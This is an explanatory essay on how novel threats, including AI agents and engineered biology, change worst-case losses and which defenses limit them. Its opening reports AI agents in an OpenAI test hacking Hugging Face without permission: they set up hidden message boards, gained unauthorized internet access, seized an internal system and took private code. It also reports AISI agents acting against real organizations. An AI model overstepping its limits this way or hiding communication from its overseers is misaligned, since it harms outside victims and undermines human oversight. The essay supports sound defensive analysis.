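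The attack partly fits the third category. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and warns other organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. But it also says that such groups don't change how break-ins work, and that basic protections are as important as ever. The individual steps resembled those of skilled human hackers, but defenders had never faced hundreds of agents that divided up the work and shared every discovery, with no person in charge.

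That unfamiliarity seems to have delayed the response. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use a hidden message board and gain unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced it to the same test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. They closed off that route and cyber tests resumed on July 7, but agents set up a new message board the next day.

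The alarms had worked, but the people who received them did not recognize what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says this is clearer in hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes the signals as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

### Why the damage stayed small

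The agents ran their own code on 41 of the programs that process data for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control of one group of servers, and downloaded four private collections of code. The attack was minor compared with NotPetya. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

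The loss was small partly because more damage would not have helped the agents with their test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. An attacker with the same access who wanted to destroy data could have done far more harm. The small loss is therefore better evidence about the agents' goal than about the strength of the defenses.

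The safeguards in OpenAI's public products might also have prevented the attack. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made the models up to 100 times less likely, or even less likely than that, to attack the systems around them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on transcripts of the incident. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was checking its own models and already knew what to look for.

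A similar incident followed within weeks. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says that some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. By the end of July, at least, defenders had experience with agents that attack outsiders during a test.

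### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures what AI can do by letting models attack simulated company networks. The first to be solved, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The results changed quickly during 2026:

| Month | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
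| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April and May networks were easy targets in some ways. They had no active defenders, the models started with network access, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore draws conclusions only about small, weakly defended networks.

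Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months on it with help from security specialists, gave it stronger protections and did not deliberately include a route for attackers. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated technical fault cut short one other run.

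Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than about 15 hours, and the median cost was $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show that the result is repeatable there without showing whether it would hold for other networks.

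The test also favored the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, said the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. He added that Zero Energy may still be more secure than many real company networks.

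The most important response for loss models came from the NCSC, which advised companies to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that AI's progress changes the risk calculation for every organization.

How much of the old curve becomes useless depends on what is new about the attack. A new way into a network changes q, the chance of success. If the intruder then steals or encrypts data as earlier intruders did, past losses are still a rough guide to how damage varies. Zero Energy is evidence about q, because the models only had to gain administrator access and did no damage afterward. S would change if the intruder could do a new kind of harm, or could hit many organizations at once when earlier intruders had to attack them one by one.

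AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At the second rate, a company that reviews its defenses once a year would face models at each review that can handle tasks about six times as long as at the previous one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models exceeded this trend, but the estimate for long tasks rests on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

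### Gaps in biological defenses

Programs that screen DNA orders compare the ordered sequences with known dangerous ones. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these programs would recognize proteins redesigned by AI. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer and submitted them to four screening programs, some of which missed many of the variants.

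The researchers worked with the programs' developers on a fix before publishing the result. After the update, the programs detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the originals. Nobody made the proteins, so the study can't show how many would have been harmful. But a filter fitted to known threats can miss new ones, and defenders sometimes find such a gap before attackers do.

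Thirty-eight scientists have warned of a much larger gap. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each main type. Scientists could eventually build bacteria from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and colleagues argue that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria, and that the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not affect them. The bacteria could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment.

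The immune system is also a defense adapted to past attacks, and no past epidemic shows how well it would work against mirror bacteria. If the bacteria were in soil and water, people could not protect themselves just by avoiding one another. The limits that stopped earlier epidemics from growing might therefore not apply, so an attack with mirror bacteria is a clear example of the third change.

But nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade and a large effort. They inferred the danger from how known organisms work and from experiments on individual mirror molecules. Mirror bacteria might also grow poorly, because many nutrients have the wrong form for them. The scientists judged the possible harm too great to test by experiment and recommended that nobody create these organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe. Amodei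 worries that an AI far more capable than today's could make it possible to build them sooner.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can also use the open-weight models that could help new attackers. Hugging Face first noticed the July attack through a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked this work because they could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

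Organizations can also look for flaws in their own systems before an attacker does. AISI had several leading models attack a copy of its systems, and each found problems worth fixing. Software companies and security teams have reported major advances in using recent models to find flaws.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone repairs it in time. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws, and defenders have 30 days before attackers get a similar model. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two weeks, about 226 will be left after 30 days. If they repair half every two days, the chance that any remain is about 3%. Haigh wants organizations to deal with flaws in systems connected to the internet within hours, but only a minority of businesses in the British survey cited earlier aimed to install updates even within two weeks.

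### Whether novelty favors the attacker

A new method can surprise its users as well as its targets, and it may produce no result at all. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons failed, NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, and OpenAI did not expect its agents to attack anyone.

Even so, uncertainty that favors neither attackers nor defenders can make the worst case worse. Suppose a new kind of attack is equally likely to do ten times as much damage as a familiar one or a tenth as much. The new attack does less damage half the time, but average damage is about five times as high. If familiar losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, losses above a given high threshold become about 16 times as common.

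Attackers also choose when to use a new method, and in computing they can often rehearse it first. A typical attempt against Zero Energy cost at most a few hundred dollars, and an attacker could practice on a similar copy of a real network. Defenders can run the same exercise, and they know their own network better. Neither side can rehearse a pandemic, so anyone who released a new pathogen would be uncertain of the result.

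An attack method stops being new to defenders after its first use if the victims survive and publish what happened. After it was attacked, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, and other companies could read about the attack within days. A thief who expects rivals to find the same method has a reason to use it quickly, which gives defenders an early and probably small example to learn from. But someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible has a reason to keep the method secret until it can do the most damage.

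## Defenses that lower the average and defenses that limit the worst case

A filter built from known attacks may miss a new one, but an offline backup protects the data however the intruder got in. These defenses affect different factors of the exceedance curve, A × q × S(x). Policing reduces the number of attempts, A, while filters and software patches reduce the chance of success, q. Backups and separate networks change S(x), the share of successful attacks that cause at least x in damage.

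Suppose a country suffers 100 breaches a year. Each costs at least $1 million, and the losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, which makes the mean loss $3 million. The government can afford either a filter that halves the number of breaches or a backup system that caps each loss at $100 million.

| | Breaches a year | Expected yearly loss | Losses of at least $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
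| Neither | 100 | $300 million | once in 316 years |
| Filter | 50 | $150 million | once in 632 years |
| Backups | 100 | $280 million | never |

An agency that had to report breaches or average losses would choose the filter. The backups lower the average loss by only 7%, but they eliminate the largest losses.

### The part of the curve each measure moves

Real measures are less tidy than these two, and each has its own weakness:

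| Measure | What it mainly reduces | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Familiar attacks of every size | New methods |
| Patches | Attacks through known flaws | Flaws that defenders have not found |
| Policing | Attempts, especially long plots | Secrecy, lone attackers |
| Separate networks | Large losses from malware that spreads | A password or supplier that all parts share |
| Offline backups | Large losses from destroyed data | Theft of data, flaws in the backups |
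| Manual fallbacks | Large losses from long outages | Lack of practice |
| Stockpiled protective equipment | Deaths and lost services in severe epidemics | Shortages, expired stock |
| Cleaner indoor air | Large epidemics of airborne disease | Infection outdoors or by touch |

The evidence is best for filters and policing because ordinary attacks are common enough to study. Frei studied security devices, and START studied terrorist plots. Policing may also reduce deadlier attacks proportionally more than smaller ones if deadlier plots take longer to prepare, as in the race model of terrorism.

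The evidence for separate networks and backups comes mostly from individual disasters such as NotPetya. One copy of Maersk's data survived that attack because a power cut happened to have taken it offline, and an offline backup is designed to give the same protection. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* recommends that copies also run on different software, so that one flaw cannot destroy them all. But backups do not help against a gang that threatens to publish the data it stole.

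Fallbacks can keep a common failure from becoming a disaster. *When disasters strike the emergency department* notes that hospitals lose power fairly often, but that this is a disaster only when the auxiliary supply fails too. Hospitals find it harder to work without computers for long. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, those that have to do so after a cyberattack take more than 24 days on average to return to normal, at an average cost of $10 million.

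Cleaner air protects people before anyone knows there is an outbreak. In a standard model of airborne infection, doubling the flow of clean air into a room cuts a 10% chance of infection to about 5%. If cleaner air prevented 40% of all infections, a disease that spreads from each patient to 1.5 others would spread to only 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. A disease that spreads to four others would still spread to 2.4, but the outbreak would grow more slowly, leaving more time for a vaccine. Stockpiled respirators could let nurses and power-plant workers keep working. Nobody has tested either measure against a severe engineered pandemic.

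### The CrowdStrike outage

A defense that lowers the average damage can make the worst case worse if too many organizations rely on it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches company computers for intruders. Windows computers that installed it crashed, and somebody had to repair each one by hand. CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners* says that Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

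Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many providers of critical services used CrowdStrike's Falcon software. Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows Devices* that emergency phone lines went down, airlines delayed or canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

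The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix put losses at about $860 million for six airlines and $36 million for 130 manufacturers, so the average airline lost roughly 500 times as much as the average manufacturer. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, considers a rival estimate of $1.7 billion for the whole event more realistic, partly because insurers told him that total losses were not far above insured losses.

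In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by checking which hospital systems still responded over the internet. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. At least 239 of the affected services directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Of the services whose recovery times they measured, most were back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. The measurements can't show how many patients were harmed.

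The outage was a common-cause failure in a product that companies had bought for protection. It was a mild one because CrowdStrike quickly produced a fix and the crash did not erase the computers' data. An attacker who controlled the same update system could have erased it.

Companies can limit such failures by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would have waited longer for protection against new attacks. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that Falcon becomes less effective over time if a customer pauses updates, though a delay of a few hours should reduce protection much less.

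Using a variety of products also limits the damage from one flaw. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) cites an analysis concluding that a more varied market in operating systems would have reduced infections by the Blaster worm of 2003. But variety can raise the average number of failures if the alternatives are less reliable. Suppose 100 companies use one security product that has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere. If they instead divide themselves equally among ten products that are just as reliable and fail independently, an average of one company a year still suffers a failure, but each product's failure hits ten companies instead of 100. If the nine additional products each have a 3% chance of failing, the average nearly triples. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) reports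 simulations of whole networks in which diversity likewise did not always improve security, because the result depended on how vulnerable each version was.

### Building behind levees

Protection can also encourage people to put more at risk. Levees, the banks that hold back rivers, work well in most years. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) finds that levees cut flood losses in American metropolitan areas by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder. But the geographer Gilbert White pointed out in 1945 that people build on land behind a levee because it looks safe.

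Suppose a river floods 1,000 homes once every ten years on average and does $50,000 of damage to each. A levee reduces the floods to one every 100 years on average. The town behind it then grows to 3,000 homes, and when the levee breaks, the deeper water does $100,000 of damage to each. The average yearly loss falls from $5 million to $3 million, but the worst flood now costs $300 million instead of $50 million.

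Levees do lead to extra building, though not inevitably. Georgic and Klaiber (2022) estimate in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with areas without levees, and that this effect weakened over the following decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* also found faster urban growth behind American levees, and suggests that regulation may have gradually reversed the trend.

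A levee can increase the danger to some homes even if nobody builds more homes behind it. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a model of the Sny Island levees on the Mississippi, which prevent about $51 million in flood damage a year. In the model, up to a third of the homes behind the levees faced a higher risk of damage than they would without levees, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levees also push water elsewhere, and in some simulations they raised floods in the town of Hannibal by up to 8 feet.

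Better computer security could have a similar effect if it led power companies to connect equipment they had kept offline, or to stop training staff to run it by hand.

### When a defense removes a rival's fear

A 2026 essay on the offense-defense balance uses three invented countries to argue that a defense against one enemy can help another enemy. Countryland fears an invasion by Nationplace and builds impenetrable walls along its borders. Its other neighbor, Stateground, secretly has contagious biological weapons, which it has never used because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls remove that danger, so Stateground can now attack. The walls might help Countryland in 99% of its possible conflicts and still lead to its destruction.

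The example works only if the walls stop nearly all movement of people, including through other countries. The essay acknowledges that an alliance with Stateground might solve the problem. Vaccines are a more realistic case. A government that had secretly vaccinated its own population would have less to fear from releasing a disease, although the pathogen might evolve until the vaccine no longer worked.

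A country whose missile defenses could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Its rival, expecting this, might build more missiles or attack sooner. The effect of missile defense depends on what each side believes about the other as well as on the technology.

### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide defenses into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

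p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability defenders can halve most often with the money they have, instead of comparing reductions in percentage points.

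Suppose c is 10% over a century, g is 20% and e is 1%:

| | Any catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Prevention halves c | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Response halves g | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Resilience halves e | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |

Cutting e by half a percentage point reduces extinction risk as much as cutting c by five percentage points. But prevention lowers the whole exceedance curve, while resilience lowers only its last point. If all three cost the same, prevention is the better choice for anyone who also wants to avoid smaller catastrophes.

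A probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is global almost at once, so money for response would achieve little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

When every layer can help, they recommend spreading a large budget across all three, because each further improvement to a layer costs more. If the first halving of risk in a layer costs $1 billion, the next $2 billion and the one after that $4 billion, then $7 billion spent on one layer cuts the risk to 1/8 of its original level. The same sum spread across all three layers buys five halvings and cuts the risk to 1/32. A budget of $1 billion buys only one halving, so it can't be spread.

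The calculation leaves out interactions between layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment. And an attacker who wants no survivors could search for the shelters that are supposed to provide resilience.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants society to speed up the development of technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. He calls this defensive acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

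One argument for widespread defenses is that the usual way of making a technology safer, releasing it and fixing what goes wrong, would be reckless with an engineered pathogen or an AI system that might escape control. Controlling access is also difficult, because governments would have to supervise every machine that can make DNA. If vaccines and treatments were available everywhere, a pandemic would be harder to cause, whoever had the machines. Attackers might give up if they expected to fail, and nobody would need to decide which people or companies deserved to have powerful technology.

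Critics reply that few technologies are defensive in every conflict, as the disputes over walls and missile defense show. They would put more effort into alliances, investigations and the institutions that find and stop threats. Others ask who will receive the new defenses. Large companies can buy the best AI security tools, but schools and volunteer programmers may not have the money or staff to use them. Average security could then improve while an attacker still got into thousands of organizations through one neglected program, as the XZ Utils backdoor nearly allowed.

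Defensive acceleration covers both kinds of defense, so its effect on the worst case depends on which defenses people accelerate. Better detection of familiar malware would mostly lower the average. Cleaner air and reliable offline backups do not depend on recognizing the attack, so they are better candidates for limiting an attack that nobody expected.

### The price of a smaller worst case

Limiting the worst case usually makes a system less efficient. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) examines this tradeoff in a model of a forest. A forester divides the land into patches with firebreaks, which take up space where trees could grow. One spark then lands at random and burns the whole patch it hits.

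A forester gets the largest average harvest by making patches small where sparks are common and large where they are rare. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patch is 100 times as large. Fire sizes then follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, so maximizing the average produces the heavy tail.

If the forester gives extra weight to large losses, the biggest patches shrink. In one simulation, the average harvest fell from 90.4% of the forest to 90.0%, or to 88.8% with a stronger aversion to large losses, and losing the whole forest became impossible. Newman and colleagues caution that the average harvest could fall further in other models. The sparks in their simulation land at random, but an arsonist would choose the largest patch, which makes limiting its size more valuable.

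Other measures require capacity that goes unused most of the time. Spare generators need maintenance, staff need practice at working without computers, and respirators expire. The United States distributed many respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

The benefits may also never appear. Suppose a stockpile costs $300 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of preventing $100 billion in losses. Its expected benefit is $1 billion a year, twice that of a filter that costs the same and reliably prevents $500 million in losses a year. But there is a 61% chance that nobody needs the stockpile in 50 years. In that case it would have cost $15 billion without preventing any losses, while the filter would have saved more than it cost every year.
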